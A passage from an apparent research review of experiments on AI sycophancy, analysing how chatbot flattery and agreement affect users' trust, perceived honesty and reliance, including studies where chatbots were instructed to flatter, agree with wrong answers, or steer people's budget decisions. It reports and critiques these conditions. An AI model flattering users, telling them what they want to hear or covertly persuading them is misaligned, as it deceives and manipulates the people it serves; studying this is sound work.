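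This counts less against claim (a) than it might seem to, because someone can regard a computer favourably without thinking it honest. And if people know that a program compliments them regardless of performance, they have little reason to suspect an ulterior motive, which Jones thought was what did the harm. The experiment was also small. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 14 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more. The similar results for flattery and sincere praise are therefore weak evidence that the two had the same effect.

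Still, the result fits a larger literature showing that flattery between people usually works. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation raised evaluations of a person's performance slightly and liking significantly more, although the effects varied with how transparent the ingratiation was. Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, found that a favourable first reaction to flattery persists even after people have consciously discounted the praise.

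Whether flattery works depends a good deal on who is judging it. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews research finding that people who receive a compliment enjoy it, think it fits their good opinion of themselves and feel they owe something in return. Observers get none of these benefits and focus on the flatterer's motive. Hamilton describes a 1967 experiment by Jones and others in which bystanders noticed insincerity better than the people being flattered did. But Du and colleagues point out that conversations with an AI rarely have bystanders. Studies that show participants someone else's chat therefore probably overstate how suspicious real users become.

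### The parts of sycophancy that people trust and distrust

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems in conversations that have no right answer. The researchers began with 30 statements on nine themes, drawn partly from dictionary definitions of sycophancy. In three online samples totaling 877 participants, each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Using factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, the researchers kept eight statements in three groups.

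In the second and third samples (291 and 295 people), some participants read a chatbot that had instructions to agree and flatter, and others read one that had instructions to challenge the user. The conversations were about moral or personal matters. Participants also rated their trust in the chatbot and its personality, including conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and dependable. This table gives the correlations in the second sample and then the third, with the user as "A":

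| Factor | Statements about the chatbot | Correlation with trust | Correlation with conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint"; did not disagree with A or question A's assumptions | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.02, 0.04 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery"; "Appeared eager to please A"; "Prioritized getting in A's good graces" | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.22, −0.25 |
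| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation"; "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.21 |
| Total score | All eight | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.04, −0.07 |

People tended to trust a chatbot less if they found it obsequious and more if they found it excited. Neither link is strong. Perceived obsequiousness had the stronger correlation with trust (−0.34), and it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust.

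The total score averages all eight statements, so it hides these opposite effects and makes sycophancy look almost unrelated to trust. For example, a chatbot that scores 3 for agreement, 4 for obsequiousness and 2 for excitement has a total of about 3.1, and so does one that scores 3, 2 and 5. The correlations suggest that people would trust the second one more.

The separate correlations probably also understate the effects. Participants who found a chatbot obsequious also tended to find it excited (r = 0.32 in both samples), so the two links with trust partly mask each other. The published figures imply that, among people who gave the same excitement score, obsequiousness and trust correlate at about −0.37 in the second sample and −0.46 in the third.

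This matters for claim (a) because an ingratiating style can include both praise and eagerness. "I'd love to help with this" mostly sounds enthusiastic, whereas telling someone with credit card debt that they have a gift for managing money is flattery. An experiment that adds both to the same reply might show no change in trust, even if each has an effect. Chatbots can also sound enthusiastic while challenging their users. In the second sample, those that did so scored 3.51 out of 5 for excitement, against 3.93 for the sycophantic ones. The gap in obsequiousness was much larger, at 2.17 against 3.82.

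The obsequiousness statements already include some of the judgement that claim (a) is supposed to predict. People who agree that flattery was "excessive" disapprove of it, and people who agree that the chatbot was trying to get into the user's good graces suspect a motive. They would be unlikely to trust the chatbot fully. The answers do suggest that people can see a chatbot as trying to please, although Rehani and colleagues labelled it ambiguously ("B"), so some participants may have pictured a person.

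The direction of cause is uncertain, as with Lalot and Bertram's correlations, because the same people rated both the flattery and their trust. The sycophantic chatbots also both praised their users and agreed with them, and ratings of praise and agreement were correlated (r = 0.61 and 0.49), so the correlations between flattery and trust can't isolate the effect of praise.

None of the scores in the table measures integrity. The researchers measured trust with three general statements, such as "I can trust B", and conscientiousness is closer to competence than to honesty. They asked about sincerity in the first sample because several dictionaries include insincerity in the definition of sycophancy. But they dropped the questions about sincerity and naturalness because the answers had no consistent relation to the other answers and caused problems in the statistical model. This is a reason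 not to treat a high sycophancy score as a low sincerity score. It is not evidence that flattery leaves perceived sincerity unchanged, because the chatbots in that sample differed in how much empathy they showed, not in how much they flattered.

### How much validation is too much

A correlation doesn't show whether trust falls steadily as flattery increases or only once it becomes excessive. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies to people in conflict with someone else, at five levels of validation. For example, a user might have rewritten a colleague's slides without asking, and the colleague is now upset. The replies in the last column below are invented to illustrate the levels:

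| Level | Label | Treatment of the user's view | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Critical | Questions or criticises it | "You should have asked before changing the slides." |
| 1 | Neutral | Takes no side | "You and your colleague see this differently." |
| 2 | Affirmative | Supports it politely and within limits | "Wanting good slides makes sense, but your colleague may feel overruled." |
| 3 | Sycophantic | Takes the user's side, with praise | "You were right to step in. It shows how much you care about quality." |
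| 4 | Hyper-sycophantic | Endorses it completely and glorifies the user | "You saved the presentation. Your colleague is lucky to work with someone so brilliant." |

One group of 501 people read AI replies about personal conflicts, and another group of 502 read replies about conflicts at work. Both kinds of conflict included disagreements over tasks and strained relationships. After each reply, participants rated how sycophantic, trustworthy, competent and warm the AI seemed, on seven-point scales.

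Participants rated each level as more sycophantic than the last, with the largest jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies. They trusted neutral or affirmative replies more than critical ones and rated them as more competent, but both ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. The drop was clearest in conflicts about work and tasks, and somewhat milder in some relationship conflicts.

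People rated the AI as least warm when its replies were critical and warmest when they were affirmative. In most kinds of conflict, more flattery than that lowered its warmth ratings. The exception was personal conflicts about relationships, where ratings rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies. Yu and Rau suggest that people in an emotional dispute may take strong validation as support.

Trust rises and then falls as replies become more flattering, so a study's result depends on what it compares flattery with. People may trust a very flattering reply about as much as a critical one, but they would trust it less than a politely supportive one. The less sycophantic chatbots in Rehani and colleagues' study challenged their users, which may be another reason total sycophancy had so little relation to trust.

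Yu and Rau controlled how validating each reply was, which makes their evidence stronger than correlations alone. But replies at the higher levels contain more agreement as well as more praise. By level 3, the AI sides with the user after hearing only one account of the dispute, and a sensible reader might distrust that verdict even if the AI delivered it in a flat tone. Yu and Rau think excessive validation made the AI seem biased, too eager to please and less reliable, but they did not test which of these impressions lowered trust.

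The measures also leave it unclear how honest people found the AI, because the trust score averages ratings of how trustworthy, honest and reliable it seemed. The score would fall by 0.5 points if honesty ratings alone fell by 1.5, if reliability ratings alone fell by 1.5, or if all three ratings fell by 0.5.

Sincerity is part of the warmth score, along with "warm" and "friendly". When warmth fell for the most flattering replies, people may have found the AI less friendly, less sincere or both. When it rose in personal conflicts about relationships, they may have believed the AI meant what it said, or enjoyed its friendliness enough to outweigh doubts about its sincerity. Separate results for "honest" and "sincere" would be better evidence on claim (a) than either average.

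### Dishonest or just a poor judge

Perceived competence fell along with trust, which fits poorly with the idea that flattery mainly damages perceived integrity. Rehani and colleagues similarly found that people who saw a chatbot as more obsequious rated its information lower in quality (r = −0.27 and −0.33) and were less inclined to rely on it to get a job done (−0.19 and −0.32). Fiske and colleagues' work on how people weigh good and bad acts had suggested that perceived competence would change little, because one mistake does little harm to a reputation for skill.

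Readers may have rated over-validating replies as less competent partly because they correctly judged the advice to be worse. In the credit card example, the advice stays the same whatever the assistant says about the user's talents, but an over-validating reply to someone in a conflict is often worse advice because it leaves out the other person's side. The wording of the competence scale could also have contributed, since Yu and Rau included "credible" in it, and an AI that seems dishonest is not very credible.

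When an assistant calls an ordinary question brilliant, a reader can doubt its integrity, concluding that it doesn't mean what it says, or doubt its competence, concluding that it can't tell an ordinary question from a brilliant one. People tend to doubt a human flatterer's integrity because they can see what the flatterer stands to gain. With software, they may be just as likely to doubt its competence. Claim (a) depends on people doubting the assistant's integrity. Researchers could ask participants whether they think the assistant "knew" that the praise was undeserved or was simply mistaken.

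Both chatbot studies therefore give claim (a) only indirect support. They show that people distrust replies they see as too flattering, but not that the replies' apparent dishonesty is the reason. No participant in either study was complimented on something they had done. Yu and Rau worded their statements as if the reader were the user ("telling me what I wanted to hear"), but they supplied the conflict, so any praise was for someone else's conduct.

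People who are flattered themselves may react differently, even when the flatterer obviously wants something from them, as a defence attorney does from a jury. In *To flatter the jury*, researchers varied how much a defence attorney ingratiated himself with mock jurors in a filmed closing argument, from not at all to highly. The jurors rated him as more trustworthy and credible as the ingratiation increased, and only his apparent confidence went down. The most ingratiating speech may have been milder than a hyper-sycophantic chatbot, so the two results can both be right.

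People may also trust a flattering chatbot more than they tell researchers. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, observers often concluded that leaders who did favours for flatterers were naive, and thought them less competent as a result. Participants who share that view might be reluctant to admit that they trust the chatbot, and so give it lower trust ratings even if they go on to take its advice.

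## Flattery combined with agreement

Because Yu and Rau's more flattering replies also agreed more with the user, their results can't show which of the two reduced trust in the AI. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied compliments and agreement separately. They found that agreeing with people can make a chatbot seem more or less genuine, depending on whether it also compliments them.

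### Two manners and two stances

Sun and Wang had 224 US adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose the topic because opinion was divided in an earlier test, with 45% of people in favour and 40% against. The chatbot's manner was either complimentary, with warm and enthusiastic language, or neutral. Its stance was either adaptive, starting balanced and then moving towards the user's opinion, or consistent, giving pros and cons throughout. Each participant talked to one of the four versions, and all four drew on the same articles.

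Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The central measure was perceived authenticity, meaning how genuine the chatbot seemed. It averaged three statements, scored in reverse: that the responses "felt artificial", that the messages "seemed insincere" and that the chatbot "is pretending something just to please its users". These are the average scores, with examples from Sun and Wang's sample conversations:

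| Manner | Stance | Example | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | Adaptive | Calls a sceptic's view "a brilliant perspective" and says research backs it | 3.55 |
| Complimentary | Consistent | Calls a worry about hacking thoughtful, then describes the industry's defences | 4.03 |
| Neutral | Adaptive | Tells an enthusiast, "Available data supports your observation" | 4.09 |
| Neutral | Consistent | Tells an enthusiast that the evidence justifies neither full acceptance nor rejection | 3.71 |

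Adapting to the user lowered the chatbot's authenticity by 0.48 points when it paid compliments but raised it by 0.38 when it was neutral. These shifts nearly cancel out, so adapting had no significant effect across all participants (p = 0.81).

The difference between the two shifts is statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.033). Neither shift is significant on its own, since the published standard errors imply p-values of about 0.09 for the drop and 0.19 for the rise. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that compliments change how people perceive agreement, and weaker evidence that a neutral chatbot seems more genuine when it agrees than when it gives a balanced response.

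The same four authenticity scores bear on claim (a), that an ingratiating style lowers perceived integrity. Compared with a neutral style, compliments lowered the score by 0.54 points when the chatbot gave way to the user and raised it by 0.32 points when the chatbot held its position, so on average they had little effect.

A plausible explanation is that people see agreement or praise alone as innocent, but become suspicious when they get both. If a chatbot agrees without praising them, they can assume their argument was convincing. If it praises their point and then argues against it, pleasing them is evidently not its priority. But if it praises them and also abandons its own position, a wish to please explains both. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Of the roughly 56 people who talked to the complimentary, adaptive chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a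 "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A man who talked to the neutral, adaptive version noticed that it agreed with him but attributed this to his "making good points".

### What happened to trust

Sun and Wang measured cognitive trust, confidence in the chatbot's skill and reliability, with pairs of opposites such as "unreliable/reliable" and "inexpert/expert". They measured affective trust, an emotional bond, with statements, including one about feeling "a sense of personal loss" without the chatbot. They also asked whether people intended to keep using the chatbot.

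To link these outcomes to the chatbot's behaviour, they used mediation analysis. This estimates how far the behaviour shifts a perception and how strongly that perception goes with trust, then multiplies the two. Two of the routes they found favour ingratiation:

- Compliments gave people a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone (4.10 against 3.56). Through this, compliments raised cognitive trust by 0.16 points, affective trust by 0.27 and intention to use the chatbot by 0.17.
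- Adapting to the user reduced psychological reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when someone pushes against their views (2.09 against 2.75). Through this, it raised cognitive trust by 0.25 and intention by 0.15, with no effect on affective trust.

Compliments and agreement work against each other in how they affect trust through authenticity. Adapting's effect on cognitive trust through authenticity was 0.16 points lower when the chatbot was complimentary than when it was neutral. Dividing that by the 0.86-point difference in authenticity suggests that one point of authenticity goes with about 0.19 points of cognitive trust. Through authenticity, adapting would then have lowered cognitive trust in the complimentary chatbot by about 0.09 points and raised it in the neutral one by about 0.07.

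These are very small amounts on a seven-point scale, and the gain from reduced irritation is larger than the loss. If the two effects add up, a complimentary chatbot that changes its position to agree with the user could still be more trusted than one that keeps its position. Sun and Wang do not report average trust for each of the four versions, so their conclusion that adapting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot holds only for the part of trust that depends on authenticity. Participants also rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so trust may have influenced the authenticity ratings.

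The versions may also have differed less than intended. Participants rated the adaptive chatbot only slightly higher than the consistent one for adjusting its views to theirs (4.58 against 4.01). One man who talked to the complimentary, adaptive version praised it because it had "pleasantly countered" his statements. The published ratings of manner, 4.97 for complimentary and 4.81 for neutral, are too close to give the reported significance level, so there is probably a misprint. An earlier test with 98 people had found a larger gap (5.22 against 4.52). Sun and Wang also acknowledge that their neutral chatbot was rather formal, so formality may account for some of the apparent effect of leaving out compliments.

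### Can flattery give agreement away?

The results suggest a worrying argument about assistants that agree without flattering:

1. When an assistant pays compliments and also comes round to the user's view, the user suspects that it is only trying to please.
2. Without the compliments, the user takes the same change of view as sincere.
3. Suspicion protects users, because it makes them give less weight to the assistant's agreement.

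If so, an assistant that agrees in a plain tone would be more dangerous than one that also flatters, and removing flattery alone could make things worse.

The idea that compliments arouse suspicion has decent support. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that praise is explicit, whereas an assistant can also affirm people implicitly, by accepting their framing of a problem. Users can see a compliment in a single reply, but to notice a change of position, they have to remember what the assistant said earlier. To notice that it never had an independent position, they would need to know what it tells people who think the opposite.

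But not everyone treats a pleasing tone as a warning. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and 12 noticed no difference. The chatbot's tone could encourage users or put them on guard, and at least one user took it as a sign that the answers might be invented.

The claim that plain agreement passes as sincere can mean that people don't notice it or that they notice and don't mind. Sun favours the first reading. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), she says that a neutral tone makes this form of influence "much harder to detect". The experiment does not establish this, because Sun and Wang asked participants whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs but reported the answers only for the adaptive and consistent stances overall, not separately for each manner.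 One participant who had the neutral, adaptive version noticed the agreement and approved of it, saying it was "totally fine for an AI to adjust" when the user's arguments are valid.

Other evidence also favours the second reading. In conversations about moral questions, Rehani and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic chatbots 4.36 out of 5 for uncritical agreement and the challenging ones 2.39, so they noticed the difference. Yet perceived agreement was unrelated to trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeing model even rated it higher on moral trust, which includes the belief that it has integrity.

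This tolerance has limits. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, describes users who wanted accuracy and lost faith in ChatGPT because it accepted their corrections, right or wrong. Its agreement was enough to reveal the problem, even without compliments. Agreement without flattery probably arouses the least suspicion on matters of opinion, such as whether self-driving cars are a good idea, because a user can't easily show that the assistant should have disagreed.

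The idea that suspicion protects people has the least support. Attitudes to self-driving cars hardly changed in any of Sun and Wang's four groups. With the neutral, adaptive chatbot, 72.9% of participants kept or strengthened their original view, the highest share of any group, compared with 67.9% with the complimentary, adaptive one. Sun and Wang take this as a sign that agreement without compliments reinforces beliefs best, but in groups of this size the gap is about three people.

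A much larger experiment tested suspicion more directly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,610 participants that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced moral trust, but people remained about as convinced that they were in the right in their own disputes. The vaguer suspicion that a compliment arouses may therefore have little effect too. Plain agreement may well look more sincere than flattering agreement, but there is little evidence so far that it has more influence.

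### Authenticity is only partly integrity

Sun and Wang's results support claim (a) only if a chatbot that seems inauthentic also seems to lack integrity. They adapted their authenticity scale from *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024), which defines authenticity as acting in line with one's true self and connects it with sincerity, honesty and credibility. Two of Sun and Wang's three statements, about insincerity and about pretending in order to please, come close to describing a lack of integrity. The third, that the responses felt artificial, does not, because a stiff, balanced reply can sound like a machine without sounding dishonest. This may be why the neutral, consistent chatbot scored as low as 3.71.

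In one of Seitz's own experiments, 355 people imagined having chest pain and described it to a healthcare chatbot. When the chatbot added phrases such as "I am sorry to hear that", it seemed warmer, but its rated authenticity fell from 5.45 to 4.55 on a seven-point scale. The added warmth increased trust and the loss of authenticity reduced it, and overall trust did not change significantly. In a later study with a physician instead of a chatbot, expressions of sympathy did not reduce authenticity.

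So a chatbot can score lower on authenticity because people don't believe software has feelings, even if they have no complaint about the honesty of its medical advice. People may also mark it down because they see claiming a feeling it doesn't have as a small dishonesty. Even then, the score partly reflects their beliefs about what machines are capable of.

Consistency, which Mayer and colleagues count among the main signs of integrity, is a bigger problem. Sun and Wang's neutral, adaptive chatbot began with a balanced view and gave it up as the user talked, yet it had the highest authenticity score of the four. Participants either missed the inconsistency or didn't think it made the chatbot less genuine, so we can't infer much from the score about whether the chatbot seemed to stick to any principles. Perceived authenticity is a fair measure of apparent sincerity, which is one part of integrity.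 Sun and Wang's experiment supports claim (a) only for that part, and only when the flatterer also moves toward the user's view.

### When people stop using a sycophantic assistant

Sun and Wang asked only about intentions, but an earlier, cruder experiment tested whether people would act on a chatbot's advice. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a custom version instructed to agree with whatever the user believed. Participants gave an initial answer to each question and a final answer after any check with the chatbot. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but not for the other two.

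Carro counted people as trusting the chatbot in practice if they used it and followed it on all three questions. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people did so, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. The gap is 36 percentage points, but because the groups were small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 51. On an eight-item questionnaire, trust rose among people who used standard ChatGPT and fell among those who used the sycophantic version, though by less than one point out of five on every item.

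To separate dislike of agreement from dislike of wrong answers, Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, trust fell significantly for those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for those who didn't (p = 0.26). This suggests that the chatbot's wrong answers caused much of the loss of trust. Carro nonetheless argues that agreement causes distrust by itself, citing the 16 people who never saw the answers and followed the chatbot throughout. Fifteen of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

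Following a chatbot that repeats your own answer only means keeping that answer, so those 15 people are a weaker example of reliance without trust than they appear. The switch fraction counts only initial disagreements, so it can't be calculated for a chatbot that never disagrees. Carro's count therefore mostly measures whether people thought it worth asking the chatbot again.

Someone with no idea when Napoleon died has a one in twelve chance of guessing the month. A chatbot that endorses every guess doesn't improve those odds, so a sensible person stops asking it, however honest it seems. A chatbot that calls the guess inspired but then gives the correct answer, May, is still well worth consulting. People may have stopped using Carro's chatbot because it was useless, and its manner may have mattered little.

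The sycophancy was also extreme. Carro rejected the work of 70 participants (41%) because they had not followed instructions or because the custom chatbot had lapsed into giving accurate answers. Removing those lapses left only the conversations in which the chatbot agreed most consistently, and dropping so many people after the groups had been formed may have made the two groups less alike. Many participants recognised the behaviour as abnormal. Asked whether they would keep using language models, 38% said they would under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. Carro names the exaggeration as the study's main limitation because it makes it hard to tell whether the tone or the substance of the replies reduced trust.

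Even so, the result is evidence against treating claim (b), that reliance stays the same, as a general rule for assistants that try to please. Reliance fell by more than a third once the assistant was trying to please people instead of giving them answers. A mildly ingratiating style gives people much less reason to stop using an assistant, because the advice is still useful and they see no errors that confirm their doubts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an assistant's warmth in its flood-budget experiment, and between 38% and 44% of participants switched their decision in every condition.

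## A praising style and actual decisions

The warm assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* praised people's questions, but it made the same case as the neutral assistant against an expert recommendation. It made that case to everyone, whatever they had first decided. Any difference in how people responded to the two assistants should therefore come from the warm one's style, not from its agreeing with them or giving worse advice.

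### The flood-budget experiment

The analysis covers 407 people in the UK, who read about Harborview, a fictional city facing worse floods as the climate changes. The city is considering StormShield, a set of barriers that adjust automatically when sensors predict a sudden change in water level. Experts have assessed the project and recommend setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget "as is" and rated their confidence in the expert evaluation from 0 to 100.

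They then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers had instructed it to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, but not to disagree with them openly or tell participants what to decide. Afterwards, participants answered both questions again.

Every reply gave a one-sentence answer, then three bullet points of explanation, then a closing sentence that invited the participant to reconsider the budget. The warm version also opened with a greeting and praise such as "Great question!", and added emojis. Separately, the researchers varied whether the assistant tailored its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, so that a nurse might get an analogy with a hospital ward. This produced four versions, each with 100 to 103 participants.

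The praise was mild. The researchers supplied a set of questions for participants to ask, so "Great question!" often complimented something the participant had not written. Such praise was unearned, like the compliment in the credit card example, but it was not about anyone's talents, and many chatbots already write this way. The experiment therefore tests everyday ingratiation, which is far milder than the glorification at the top of Yu and Rau's scale.

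### Confidence moved but decisions did not

The researchers treat the change in confidence as a measure of persuasion and the change in the decision as a measure of reliance. The results differ:

| Assistant | Confidence in the experts, before and after | Fall | First approved the budget | Then rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 66.5 → 55.0 | 11.5 | 68 | 41 (60%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 66.6 → 62.6 | 4.0 | 73 | 42 (58%) |
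| Neutral, tailored | 67.3 → 62.9 | 4.4 | 72 | 39 (54%) |
| Warm, tailored | 68.7 → 60.5 | 8.2 | 78 | 44 (56%) |

The plainest assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the drop about 7 points smaller. Combining them restored most of the persuasive effect.

The evidence for this pattern is only moderate. After adjusting for personality and familiarity with AI, the researchers estimated a 7.7-point reduction from warmth alone, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 1.1 to 14.3. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth made no significant difference (p = 0.43). The researchers conclude that combining the two cues restored persuasiveness, because the warm, tailored assistant did not differ significantly from the plain one. But it did not differ significantly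 from the single-cue versions either, so its persuasiveness could match theirs or the plain assistant's.

They suspect that extra warmth or a sudden reference to someone's hobbies feels uncanny on its own, while a very friendly chatbot can mention hobbies without seeming odd. They did not ask participants how natural or manipulative the replies seemed, so this remains a guess. The wording may also have affected the results. The model phrased the fixed arguments itself, and its warm replies were easier to read, even within the bullet points. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant (p = 0.26), but readability changed along with warmth, so they can't fully separate the two.

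Decisions hardly varied. Everyone who first approved the budget disagreed with the assistant's case, so the last column of the table can be read as the fraction of them who switched, which was between 0.54 and 0.60. The range of 38% to 44% given earlier counts all participants, including those who rejected the budget from the start. Warmth had no significant direct effect on the final decision (standardised estimate −0.042, p = 0.607). An earlier version of the analysis, which excluded 27 participants as outliers, gave much the same result.

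Confidence and decisions may have diverged because the two questions measure different things. After the conversation, two thirds of participants rejected the budget, although their average confidence in the experts was still 60 out of 100. Someone can respect an evaluation and still refuse the budget "as is", perhaps because they would prefer a smaller one. If a little doubt is enough to make someone reject the budget, an 11-point fall in confidence would affect the decision little more than a 4-point fall.

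The experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so the assistant may not have caused all the switching. Of the 116 people who rejected the budget at first, 11 later approved it even though they had just heard arguments against it, so some people evidently change their minds for other reasons. The lack of such a group makes the overall level of reliance uncertain, but it doesn't bias the comparison between warm and neutral assistants.

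### What the null result rules out

A null result is evidence of no effect only if its confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

Combining the tailored and untailored versions gives the most precise comparison. Of the people who first approved the budget, 80 of 140 (57.1%) rejected it after talking to a neutral assistant and 86 of 151 (57.0%) after talking to a warm one. With only 291 people, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, running from about 12 percentage points fewer rejections with the warm assistant to about 11 points more.

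The comparison is even less precise if it includes only the untailored assistants, which most closely match claim (b), that an ingratiating style leaves reliance unchanged. For these, *Personalized to Persuade* estimates the total effect of warmth, including any effect through trust, at −0.054 on a standardised scale, with an interval from −0.217 to 0.109. The researchers' model predicts that 59% of initial approvers would reject the budget after talking to the plain assistant. For the warm assistant, the interval corresponds to a rejection rate between roughly 39% and 68%. At the low end, a warm greeting would cut the assistant's influence by a third, which a developer would want to know.

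Statisticians handle this problem with equivalence testing. Researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the whole interval, usually a 90% one, is smaller than that effect in either direction. For the combined counts, the 90% interval is just inside 10 points either way. Someone who had decided in advance that changes of less than 10 points were unimportant could therefore treat the result as evidence of no meaningful effect, but someone who cared about a change of 5 points could not. Even narrowing the 95% interval to 5 points either way would take about 1,500 people who first approve the budget, or about 2,100 participants at this experiment's approval rate.

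The combined counts rule out anything like the 36-point drop that Carro found with a chatbot that agreed with whatever people believed. This supports the suspicion that Carro's participants were put off mainly by useless answers rather than an eager manner.

### Why the style had little chance to matter

Several features of the experiment made a null result more likely. Participants decided yes or no, so a shift in their views showed up only if it was large enough to change their answer. If they had proposed a sum of money instead, the researchers could have calculated a weight of advice and detected smaller shifts.

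Participants also had nothing to lose, because Harborview is fictional and their pay did not depend on their choices. Mayer and colleagues' model implies that with perceived risk so close to zero, an assistant could lose a good deal of trust before anyone stopped following its advice.

The contrast in style was also modest. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the neutral assistants 4.49 for warmth and the warm ones 5.41. The difference is clear, but the neutral assistants were already above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. The warm assistants also mixed praise with general enthusiasm. Rehani and colleagues found that people trust a chatbot less when it seems obsequious and more when it seems excited, so the compliments and the emojis may have had opposite effects on trust.

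The kind of advice may matter more than any of this. The assistant gave reasons, and people can find a reason convincing without thinking much about who offered it. Participants would have had to rely far more on its honesty if it had only asserted that engineers had tested the barriers and found them safe. It also argued against most participants' first decision. In Sun and Wang's experiment, compliments seemed suspicious only from a chatbot that also changed its view to match the user's, so people may mind flattery least when it comes from an assistant that disagrees with them.

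### Praise without a loss of perceived honesty

After the second decision, participants filled in questionnaires on emotional trust and "competent trust", adapted from research on online shopping. *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) studied product recommendation tools and found that emotional trust influenced people's intention to use such a tool beyond the effect of their beliefs about it.

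In the flood experiment, emotional trust meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant for the decision. The "competent trust" scale, despite its name, measured something close to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity. Its three statements are that the assistant provides unbiased information about StormShield, is honest and is "of integrity", and none is about skill. The experiment therefore tests claim (a), that an ingratiating style lowers perceived integrity, as well as claim (b).

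Warmth had no detectable effect on either kind of trust. Competent trust averaged 4.83 out of 7 for the warm assistants and 4.94 for the neutral ones. After adjustment, the warm assistants scored 0.07 points lower, and the published standard error implies an interval from a drop of about 0.33 to a rise of about 0.19. People answered the three statements so similarly (a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum) that the average is unlikely to hide a separate fall in perceived honesty. The result is less certain for the untailored assistants, which averaged 4.87 with warmth and 5.09 without it. Those data are compatible with a true drop of more than half a point.

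This is some of the most direct evidence so far on claim (a), and it goes against the claim, at least for mild praise from an assistant that holds its position. People kept following the advice, but they did not clearly see the assistant as less honest, so the result on decisions does not show that they overlooked doubts about its honesty. They may have kept relying on it simply because their trust in it had not changed.

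Distrust is unlikely to explain the fall in persuasiveness. If "Great question!" had weakened the arguments by making the assistant seem insincere, its honesty ratings should have fallen too, but they didn't. The researchers also found no significant indirect effect through either kind of trust.

Competent trust predicted decisions (standardised estimate 0.209, p = 0.040), while emotional trust did not (p = 0.243). In the researchers' model, each extra point of competent trust is associated with a roughly 7 percentage point higher chance that an initial approver rejects the budget. A fall of a third of a point, the largest consistent with the combined data, would therefore lower the rate by only about 2 points. So perceived honesty can slip a little without visibly affecting what people do. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues' warning labels slightly lowered moral trust but did not lower the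 chatbot's influence.

The 7-point figure is a correlation, however, and the order of the questions makes it weaker evidence. Participants rated the assistant after making their final decision, and someone who has just changed their mind has a reason to describe whatever changed it as honest. This problem affects the comparison between warm and neutral assistants less, because about the same share of people switched in each group.

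The researchers also report that competent trust was associated with greater persuasion and emotional trust with less. Their explanation is that people don't defer to someone who seems warm but incompetent. This does not fit the questionnaire, because participants rated the assistant's honesty, not its competence. The two trust scores also share about 56% of their variation, and opposite signs in a statistical model are hard to interpret when measures overlap that much.

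Greater trust did not always go with greater reliance. People who said they were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" gave the assistant lower scores for competent trust, yet they were more likely to reject the budget. The researchers suggest that these participants were overconfident about their ability to judge AI advice. Whatever the reason, some people follow an assistant whose honesty they rate lower, and in this experiment that difference was due to the users rather than the assistant's manner.

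### Wrong answers and unsure users

The budget question has no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the 57% who switched were too easily swayed or had heard a good argument. The lack of a correct answer also limits the comparison of styles, because a warm manner could lead people to accept more bad advice and less good advice without changing the total amount of switching.

The same three researchers had already run an experiment that could detect this. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, and a warm or neutral chatbot answered three correctly and three wrongly. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the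 pages they visited.

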